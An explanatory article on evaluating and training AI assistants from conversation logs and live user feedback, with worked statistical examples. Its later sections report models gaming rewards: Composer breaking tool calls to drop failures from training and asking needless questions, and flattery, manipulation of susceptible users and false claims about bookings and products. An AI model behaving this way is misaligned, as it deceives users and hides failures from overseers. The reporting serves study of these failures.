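Let hₜ be the history at turn t, meaning everything the assistant has received and written so far. At each turn the policy picks an action aₜ, and the user responds. To estimate the outcome under a target policy π that makes every choice, an analyst weights a conversation of T turns by a product:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ π₀(aₜ | hₜ).

Suppose the action is only the choice between two models, A and B, for each reply. The logging router picked B for 60% of turns, and the target policy would pick it for 90%. Each reply from B multiplies the weight by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and each reply from A multiplies it by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Ten replies from B give a weight of about 58, and ten from A give less than one in a million. The effective sample size falls to 4% of the log after ten turns and below the 1% threshold after 15. Treating the model as the action kept the weights small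 for single requests, but it isn't enough to control them in long conversations.

If the log has a result for every turn, such as whether the tests passed, each result needs only the ratios up to that turn. A result at turn 3 then has a weight of at most 3.4. This usually reduces the variance, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it doesn't always. This weighting can't help with a day-30 outcome, which comes after every turn and so needs all the ratios.

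### Frustration as both cause and effect

Suppose a system randomly picks model A or model B to answer the first message in each of 2,000 conversations. A's first reply frustrates 60% of users, and B's frustrates 20%. A router then sends 80% of frustrated users to B for the second reply, but only 20% of calm users. For calm users, fixes succeed 80% of the time if A gives the second reply and 90% if B does. For frustrated users, the rates are 40% and 50%.

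| Method | A at both turns | B at both turns | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 69% | 70% | 1 point |
| Ordinary adjustment for frustration | 64% | 74% | 10 points |
| G-formula (the true values) | 56% | 82% | 26 points |

The raw averages are wrong because the router moved most of A's frustrated users to B, so those who stayed with A were mostly calm. Frustration is therefore a confounder for the second reply. The usual adjustment applies the overall share of frustrated users, 40%, to both models. Because the first reply caused much of that frustration, using the same share for both removes the 16 points of B's lead that come from frustrating fewer users. Statisticians call this problem *time-varying confounding*.

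The *g-formula*, which the statistician James Robins introduced in 1986, uses the share of frustrated users that each first reply would produce:

value = Σₗ P(L = l | a₁) × E[Y | a₁, l, a₂].

Here L is the user's mood after the first reply. For A this gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56%, and for B it gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. In a longer conversation the analyst does the same at every turn, predicting how users respond to each reply and drawing the next reply from the target policy.

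The mistake can hide an effect completely. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses constructed data on 15,000 people in which two rounds of treatment cut a risk from 66% to 48%. In the raw comparison, the risk was higher with treatment (51%) than without it (39%). Ordinary adjustment gave 59% for both groups, while the g-formula recovered the true values.

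The g-formula requires *sequential unconfoundedness*, which means that at every turn, given the logged history, the choice of model must be unrelated to how the conversation would go under either model. A user's hidden patience can affect both frustration and success without breaking this condition, as long as it doesn't affect the choice of model. The condition fails if a developer switches models halfway through because she has realised the bug is harder than it looked.

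### Correcting predictions turn by turn

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Let q̂(hₜ, a) be the predicted final outcome if the assistant takes action a now and follows the target policy afterwards. Starting from the last turn and working backwards, the analyst computes

V̂ₜ = q̂(hₜ, π) + ρₜ × (V̂ₜ₊₁ − q̂(hₜ, aₜ)),

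where ρₜ is the ratio for that turn alone, q̂(hₜ, π) averages the prediction over the target policy's choices, and the last V̂ is the observed outcome. Each turn's prediction is corrected by what the later turns showed. For "always B" in the 2,000 conversations, the standard error is 5.8 points with plain weighting and 2.1 points with this method and an accurate outcome model.

The ratios still multiply, so an error at turn 10 is scaled by all ten. Jiang and Li prove that if the future can depend on the whole history, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs does with a perfect outcome model. Some methods avoid the growth in variance by assuming that a short logged summary contains everything relevant about the past. This assumption is hard to defend when a user remembers a bad experience from last week.

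Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, avoid this by estimating the effect of a small change to the logging policy. For a router with two models, each turn contributes the final outcome multiplied by 1 ÷ π₀(B) if B replied, or by −1 ÷ π₀(A) if A did. These contributions are added across turns, which avoids a long product. In the example, raising B's chance by one percentage point at both turns would raise the success rate by about 0.24 points. A team can use this method to adjust a router gradually, but not to evaluate a model that does not appear in the log.

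### A health coach with seven users

Real conversation logs are often too small for any of these methods. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* compared having a coach use tools, such as web search and running code, on every turn with never using them. Seven students rated 280 of the coach's 350 replies. The reconstructed propensities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

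| Estimated value | Never use tools | Always use tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tool success and engagement | 0.328 | 0.229 |
| User satisfaction | −0.623 | −0.654 |
| Weighted total | 0.044 | 0.304 |

The policy of always using tools had the best total score, even though it scored lower on both components. Tool success counted more toward the total for users with high health literacy, and those users had better tool results under this policy. The gain in the average therefore depends on weights the researchers chose.

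The policy did worst for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Their estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower with constant tool use than without tools, and their tool and engagement score was also lower. But the study split seven people into four groups, an average of fewer than two per group, so this result may reflect one student's experience.

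The researchers claim to estimate only the value of each turn, taking the earlier conversation as given. Average ratings fell from 4.36 stars in the first five turns to 4.12 after turn 15. If early tool use contributed to that decline, their estimates don't include that effect.

### Simulated users

The g-formula requires a prediction of how users respond to each reply, which a language model can make by writing the user's next message. A team can then have a new assistant talk to thousands of simulated users without reweighting the logged conversations.

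Teams often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated one. They commonly label each logged conversation after it ends and train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this causes *look-ahead bias*, because the ending depended partly on what the assistant in the logs did. A simulator told that the user "ends up frustrated" will write angry messages even to a new assistant that makes no mistakes.

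In one example, shoppers buy one item 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it and another item 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the better item and should succeed 80% of the time. But if half of the simulated shoppers are labeled "will buy" to match the log, the simulated success rate stays at 50%.

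They propose three remedies. The first limits the simulator to traits fixed before the conversation, the second updates the user's mood at each turn from the history so far, and the third gives the simulator a description of the assistant it is talking to. They tested these on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and on conversations with shopping assistants. With a terse assistant that was absent from the training data, real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per turn. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and one that combined the second and third remedies wrote 11.8.

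The results on WildChat were more mixed. A simulator that updated the user's mood came close to the real conversation length, averaging 4.8 turns compared with 4.3, while one given a summary of the whole conversation averaged 7.4. But real users gradually refined their request in 48% of conversations, and both simulators did so in only about 30%. These tests measure how realistic the messages are, so they don't establish that a simulator would rank two assistants correctly.

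Comparisons with people give reasons to doubt results from simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely pushed back, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 and people scored 93. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the language model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, which is almost the whole gap between A and B.

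A simulated user's errors are most dangerous when they favour one assistant, and existing checks can miss them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four sets of simulator tests detected it.

### Learned world models

When an agent mostly interacts with websites or files, a team can simulate the websites or files instead of the user. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained this kind of simulator, called a *world model*, on an old agent's logs. The new agent picks an action, the world model generates a numerical summary of what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the task ends. Another part of the system predicts the reward.

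They tested it in six settings, including online shopping and household tasks described in text. In most settings, they created five versions of an agent by replacing different shares of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, then compared the estimated ranking of the versions with the real one. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Importance weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust method −0.15. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

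This is a clear improvement, but the problem was easy because agents that act more randomly usually do much worse. Most settings had only five versions, so the confidence intervals were very wide, and one ran from −0.91 to 1. The world model had to rank the agents, not estimate their success rates, and none of the environments included a person who could lose patience.

### Users who learn, change or leave

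A simulator trained on a log also reflects the kind of users in that log. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that WildChat users resemble the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot much more than its typical users.

They also followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024. Task completion rose by only 0% to 2% over an individual user's history. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and were already visible in their early conversations. A team that compares this month's model with last month's could therefore mistake a change in who signed up for an improvement in the model.

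This suggests that selection may explain much of the higher success rate among long-standing Claude users, although Anthropic thinks they may have learned through practice. The Copilot study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers an older product and two people who checked whether tasks had been completed agreed on only 62% of conversations.

Users leaving can reverse a comparison even after random assignment. Suppose a team assigns A to 1,000 users and B to another 1,000, and each group is half experts and half novices. After a month, 400 of A's novices have stopped using it, while all of B's users have stayed. If the success rates for experts and novices haven't changed, A's remaining users succeed 73% of the time and B's 70%. A's rate is higher because the users it served worst have left. With one task per remaining user, A produces 440 working fixes for the 1,000 people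 assigned to it, and B produces 700.

A model also changes what people ask for. If B's 1,000 users come to trust it, they may bring 2,000 bugs a month instead of 1,000, including harder ones, and its success rate may fall from 70% to 60%. They would still get 1,200 working fixes a month instead of 700. Adjusting for difficulty would be the same mistake as adjusting for frustration, since B caused part of that difficulty. Counting requests would also mislead, because a user whose bugs stay fixed may send fewer requests. The team needs an outcome for each assigned user over the whole period, such as how many of the user's bugs remain unsolved.

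### Randomising messages or people

If a coin flip picks the model for every message, the team can estimate the effect of one reply within a conversation that mixes both models. In the two-turn example, B would lead by 16 points when the team compares first replies and by 10 points when it compares second replies. Using B throughout has an effect of 26 points, which neither comparison measures. Only one in 1,024 ten-turn conversations would get B every time.

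If a test randomises each message separately, almost every user will get both models over several weeks. If A's mistakes make people leave, the team loses their later messages to B as well, so it can't tell from the test that A drove them away. Randomising whole conversations would measure the effect of frustration within a session, but not its effect on whether the user comes back.

Randomising by user and keeping the assignment for weeks captures these effects together, including learning, changes in requests and departures. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used this design to study loneliness and dependence, randomly assigning each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot format and conversation task for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired that 981-person trial with three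 months of logs from about 6,000 heavy users. Such logs can show that people's use changed, but not whether the chatbot caused the change.

A 28-day trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to discuss personal or other topics with ChatGPT every day. It found that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. Researchers could not have attributed such a shift to one version of the assistant if they had randomised single messages.

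The trial has to last long enough for habits to settle. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how people may use a new feature heavily at first and then lose interest, or use it more as they get used to it. Sadeghi and colleagues estimate these effects with a *difference-in-differences*, which compares how the two groups change over time. If B leads by 4 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth, the estimate is 6 points. This reflects learning only if nothing else, such as different kinds of people leaving each group, changed the gap.

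Users can also affect each other, for example when a developer teaches a colleague a technique she learned from B. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows how to measure this with two levels of randomisation. In a trial of a medical chatbot, randomly chosen patients of 117 physicians had access, while no patients of another 62 physicians did. Comparing patients with and without access who share a physician estimates the effect of a patient's own access. Comparing patients without access across the two groups of physicians shows whether physicians changed how they treated all their patients when some had the chatbot. The researchers also followed patients for three months after the trial to look for lasting effects.

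A software company could randomise teams first and then developers within them, though it would need many teams.

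## Training the assistant on its own logs

A company that can estimate a new model's value from a log can also search for the model with the highest estimate. Searching makes errors in the estimates more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 candidate models all have a true success rate of 60%, and each model's estimate has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest estimate will typically be about 76%. Training compares far more candidates, because every small adjustment to a model creates a new one, so it tends to find models whose estimates are too high.

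### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, deal with this by penalising uncertain estimates. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − λ × √(variance of the weighted outcomes ÷ n).

V̂ is the inverse propensity estimate with capped weights, and the square root is its standard error. The team chooses λ, which sets how much uncertainty counts against a policy. (They write the formula as a loss to minimise, which is equivalent.)

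In the router's log of 1,000 tasks, "always A" has an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 2 points, and "always B" has 70% with 5.5 points. With λ = 1, the scores are 58% and 64.5%, so the method chooses B. If the log had only 100 tasks in the same proportions, the scores would be about 54% and 53%, and the method would choose A. Swaminathan and Joachims prove a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once. With high probability, no policy's true value falls below its estimate by more than a multiple of the standard error plus a term that shrinks as the log grows. The multiple is larger when the method can choose from a richer set of policies.

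Capping the weights too low can make the method choose the worse model. Their rule of thumb sets the cap near the largest logged propensity divided by the smallest, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for the router. But "always B" gives B's tasks a weight of 5, and capping that weight at 4 lowers B's estimate to 56%, below A's 60%, so the method chooses A even though B is better.

A policy can also exploit the way a team scores outcomes. Suppose the team counts each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and trains for the lowest total. If a policy sends every task to model C, which never appears in the log, every row gets a weight of zero and the policy's estimated failure rate is 0%. The variance penalty doesn't help, because a column of zeros has no variance. Swaminathan and Joachims fix this by shifting the scores so that a failure counts as 0 and a success as −1. The policy that always picks model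 C still gets zero, but zero is now the worst possible score, so in effect anything the log doesn't cover is treated as a failure.

If every logged output has a positive score, a policy can raise its total by making even bad outputs more likely. With ratings from one to five stars, for example, a one-star answer still adds to the total. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that the plain weighted objective is highest when the policy reproduces every logged output, good or bad.

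Both problems arise because training can change how much of the log the policy covers. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting* and recommend self-normalising the estimate. Adding a constant to every score then adds the same constant to every policy's estimate, so their ranking stays the same.

Self-normalising leaves one more loophole, which Lawrence and colleagues also describe. Suppose the log contains a five-star answer scored 1.0 and a four-star answer scored 0.8. A policy that never writes the four-star answer gets a perfect 1.0, even if it writes the five-star answer only once in a thousand attempts and something worse than anything in the log the rest of the time.

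### What translation logs taught

Researchers first applied these objectives to generated text in machine translation, where a commercial service normally shows users only its most probable translation. The resulting log lacks overlap, and Swaminathan and Joachims had warned that learning from such a log can miss the best policy, however large the log is.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, trained a translation system on deterministic logs by ignoring the propensities and making well-scored translations more likely. To prevent the loopholes, they self-normalised the objective and added a reward model that predicted scores for translations the log didn't contain.

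The feedback was simulated by scoring each translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. On German talks, the original system scored 22.8. Self-normalising alone added 0.7 points, and adding the reward model raised the gain to 2.0. A system trained for that kind of talk scored 25.6. Logging randomly drawn translations, which gives alternative translations a chance to appear in the log, produced almost the same gain, at 2.1 points. Logging without random draws may have done nearly as well because the variety of input sentences provides some exploration by itself. The reward model can also score translations outside the log, so the result depends heavily on whether its scores are accurate.

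Feedback from real users was much less helpful than simulated feedback. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles on eBay. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had no correlation with the users' (−0.05). The annotators also agreed poorly with one another. The shoppers' ratings might have reflected the photograph, the product or the purchase.

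Training on the star ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.2, slightly below the original 28.4, and training on randomly shuffled ratings gave the same 28.2. Adding a reward model raised the predicted user rating by 1.5 points, but the reward model overrated bad translations, and the system's output needed 64 corrections per 100 words instead of 58.

Ordinary training on the five-star translations alone worked much better, raising the score to 34.4, but the ratings contributed almost nothing to the gain. Training on a random selection of logged translations of the same size reached 34.2, and training on the whole log reached 34.5. The system had benefited from seeing product titles. Without the random selection for comparison, the improvement would have appeared to come from user feedback.

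A signal tied to the shopper's task did help. If someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the search words indicated which Spanish words the title should contain. Training on these matches raised the share of title words that matched the search to 68%, compared with 63% for training on the log alone. The BLEU score barely changed (34.5 compared with 34.4), so the gain was mostly in the measure being trained for.

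### Learning from old conversations

Recent methods for language models get more from each message, but most don't correct for the logging policy. An exception is Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their data consist of prompts with two answers from an old model and a person's choice between them. They estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to the old model's by

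average predicted preference + average of [weight × (actual choice − predicted choice)].

The weight is the probability of the answer under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. As with other doubly robust estimators, the result is correct in large samples if either the old model's probabilities or the predicted preferences are correct. Standard methods lack this protection because training against a learned reward model is sensitive to errors in that model, while *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the reward model, is sensitive to errors in the old model's probabilities.

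Xu and colleagues still need weights for whole answers, so they clip the largest ones and penalise the new model for moving far from the old one. Their method also assumes that someone judged every pair. This assumption is reasonable for paid annotators, but a user normally sees one answer and often says nothing about it.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses the feedback that people write in their messages. In the WildChat collection, 27% of user messages repeat a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. The model rewrites its earlier answer using the feedback and is then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite. A second version generates 64 answers to each request and ranks them with a reward model that is also given a summary of the user's past preferences. This version had a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow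 instructions.

Neither version uses propensities. The researchers wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so they replaced its answers with new ones from Llama, the model they were training. But the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so a complaint that an answer was too vague may be paired with a Llama answer that was not vague. The rewriting method also provides no training signal from people who gave up without complaining.

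In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) name the mismatch between old logs and new models as a main difficulty. They handle it with checks rather than by weighting the logged data. Their system turns each complaint into rules for a better answer, groups similar requests, and measures how much these rules differ from those the model would have suggested by itself. When the gap is small, the system trains an add-on to the model directly. When the gap is large, or the add-on fails a test by an AI judge, it trains a critic that suggests revisions to the model's drafts.

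A surprising complaint could be valuable knowledge or noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. A familiar complaint is safer to train on if noise rarely agrees with what the model has already learned. If half of all complaints are noise, and good complaints are ten times as likely as noise to look familiar, only 1 in 11 familiar complaints is noise. But if users ask for flattery and the model already tends to flatter, bad feedback will look just as familiar as good feedback, and half of the familiar complaints will still be noise.

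*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest statement about the missing correction for logs that another model may have written. Its method splits a message into corrections that any good answer would need, preferences that suit only some requests, and material to ignore. It uses the corrections to train the model's default behaviour and the preferences to train a separate reviser. According to an appendix, correcting exactly for the other model would require probability ratios that the logs don't contain, so the method goes without this step in training both.

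Li and colleagues show that the update from the log differs from the ideal update by at most 2 × G × D, where G is the largest size either update can have. D measures the distance between the partial answers in the log and those the current model would write, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At D = 1 the bound is 2G, so the two updates could point in opposite directions. The guarantee is useful only when the current model writes much like the one that produced the log. In their experiment with real users, however, the logged answers came from OpenAI's GPT models, while the models in training were Qwen and Ministral.

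That experiment also shows that simulated feedback can look much better than real feedback. Li and colleagues judged the first feedback fully usable on 97% of tasks with simulated users, compared with 50% with real users. Training on simulated feedback raised Qwen's average benchmark score from 49 to 56. Training on real feedback raised Ministral's win rate on new user requests by only about one point, although Ministral improved more on general tests of instruction following.

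### Training on live users

A company with enough traffic can avoid the ratios by constantly collecting new data. Suhr and Artzi (2023), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, did this on a small scale. People gave an agent instructions and sent positive or negative feedback as they watched it carry them out. Over thousands of interactions, the share of instructions it executed correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. Those users could see the result they were rating, but users of a coding assistant often can't.

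The code editor Cursor uses live training for Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

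0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient*, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. Its updates are unbiased only if the current model produced the data, so Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and updates the model again every 1.5 to 2 hours.

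The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, developers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing them fewer suggestions they would have rejected, which saves attention but adds little useful code.

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which they turn billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. The article gives no sample sizes or error margins. Faster responses could have reduced dissatisfied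 follow-ups without any improvement in the code.

### How Composer escaped its penalties

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then stayed out of the training data.

Suppose an agent gets 700 routine tasks, of which it can complete 90%, and 300 hard ones, of which it can complete 20%.

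| | Tasks in the training data | Successes | Success rate in the data | Success rate on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every task | 1,000 | 690 | 69% | 69% |
| Breaks the call on hard tasks | 700 | 630 | 90% | 63% |

Breaking the call raises the recorded success rate by 21 points, but the assistant completes 60 fewer tasks. Scoring only accepted outputs also makes an assistant look good by leaving out bad cases, but here the model's own behaviour decides which cases count. This selection is harder to correct than selection by users, because training strengthens whatever behaviour removes the bad cases. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, that lowers the 90% to 63%, so trying every task becomes the better strategy.

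The second way Composer avoided penalties was less obvious. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Suppose a working edit scores 1, a failed edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of working has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking scores better even when the request is perfectly clear. Jackson and colleagues say that without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

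Tab also gets a reward of zero for doing nothing, which is useful because a developer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But if an agent does nothing about a bug it was assigned, the developer still has the bug. The agent's reward should therefore depend on the final result of each assigned task, whether the agent edits code, asks a question or makes a broken tool call along the way. Asking a question would then raise the reward only when the answer improved the final result.

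### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant on an even narrower signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, though this correlation doesn't show that training the assistant to get more hearts would make people stay.

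A reward model was trained on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts that version received in live tests. This was good evidence that it could predict hearts for models not trained to get them.

They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. The rewards for helpfulness and safety were fixed. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

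| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version also started ending conversations for no reason. For example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, an assistant trained to get hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

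Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A good conversation probably led to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model could predict hearts more accurately by treating the goodbye as a sign of success. The assistant then said goodbye even when the conversation had not gone well.

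Goodbyes can't explain most of the rise in hearts. If the extra 2.1% of messages with "bye" got hearts at twice the usual rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Han and colleagues observed. The rest must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone, which are harder to classify as cheating or improvement. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

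The 9.7% result is also less certain than it looks, because Han and colleagues randomised users but calculated the standard error as if every prompt were independent. If each user sent ten prompts and reactions from the same user had a correlation of just 0.02, the result would no longer be statistically significant. The 28% result would remain significant unless the standard error were three times as large. Neither result shows that people were better off, because the paper reports hearts, not what users went on to achieve or whether they came back.

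### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

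OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

Random assignment couldn't have helped if OpenAI judged the versions by how much people liked them, since the new reward encouraged nearly the same thing. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

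### Finding the users who can be misled

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges, and the rest for giving sound advice.

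Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it behaved well with nearly everyone else. This would have little effect on an average. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible. If their thumbs-up rate rises from 40% to 90% and other users' rate stays the same, the overall rate rises by one point, which the company would see as a small improvement.

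In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of making the trip instead. The filter was less likely to catch this harmful strategy, so examples of it remained in the training data.

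Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The added data did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which would have made the model look safer than it was. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on those tests were no different from the original model's.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers described the susceptible ones as gullible and dependent. The results held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, and similar harm appeared in the larger Gemma 2 models. The experiments don't measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, but they show that training can affect how a model treats such users even if they are uncommon.

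### Rating after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when the evaluator gives the rating. In its main experiment, an assistant advises a shopper who can't see the full details of three products. Suppose the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the assistant says so, the shopper buys nothing. If it claims that one of them does, the shopper may leave happy, rate the assistant highly and discover the problem at home.

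The score for the shopper's real benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have been suitable. As Llama 2 trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. The trained assistant falsely told the shopper that two of the televisions had 8K resolution.

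In *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the assistant after seeing the result. With this method, both satisfaction and real benefit rose during training, and real benefit became positive. The shopper only needed to see whether the chosen product had the required feature, not everything about the alternatives. The method also increased real benefit in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with human participants, it improved both their results and their satisfaction.

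The simulation must not depend on what the assistant told the user, or the assistant could improve the simulated outcome by describing the television dishonestly. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead people, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. This seems right for false claims, but the assistant could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. In their experiment, the simulator could check a table of product features. A coding team would need a similar check, such as running the date function with the clock set forward to the night of the time change.

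### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues defend live training. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, and there may be nobody to object. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. Jackson and colleagues see each attempt to cheat as a kind of bug report that the company can use to improve the reward.

Composer's history partly supports this, since Cursor found and corrected both escapes. But Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, so the discovery depended on staff watching the right metric. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. Users can report only the failures they notice, and they have to notice them soon enough to affect training.

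Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour. Suppose it can write either careful or quick patches. Careful patches satisfy 85% of users within the hour, and 80% of those patches still work on day 30. Quick patches satisfy 90% because they arrive sooner, but only 60% of them still work on day 30. Every update would favour quick patches, and with a new version every five hours, Cursor could make 144 updates before the first 30-day outcome arrived. Tracking whether edits persist might not help, because broken code can persist too.

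By the time the bug reports arrive, Cursor has already replaced the versions they concern. To train on those outcomes, it would have to correct for the difference between the old versions and the current one, which requires the ratios that live training was meant to avoid. Cursor's approach therefore works best for faults that users can see quickly. For late outcomes, a company has to choose between updating more slowly, correcting for old data and predicting the outcomes early.

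Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours and will then judge finished work instead of a single edit. Their feedback should be rarer but more informative. It would reveal a program that fails the first time the developer runs it, but not one that fails a month later.
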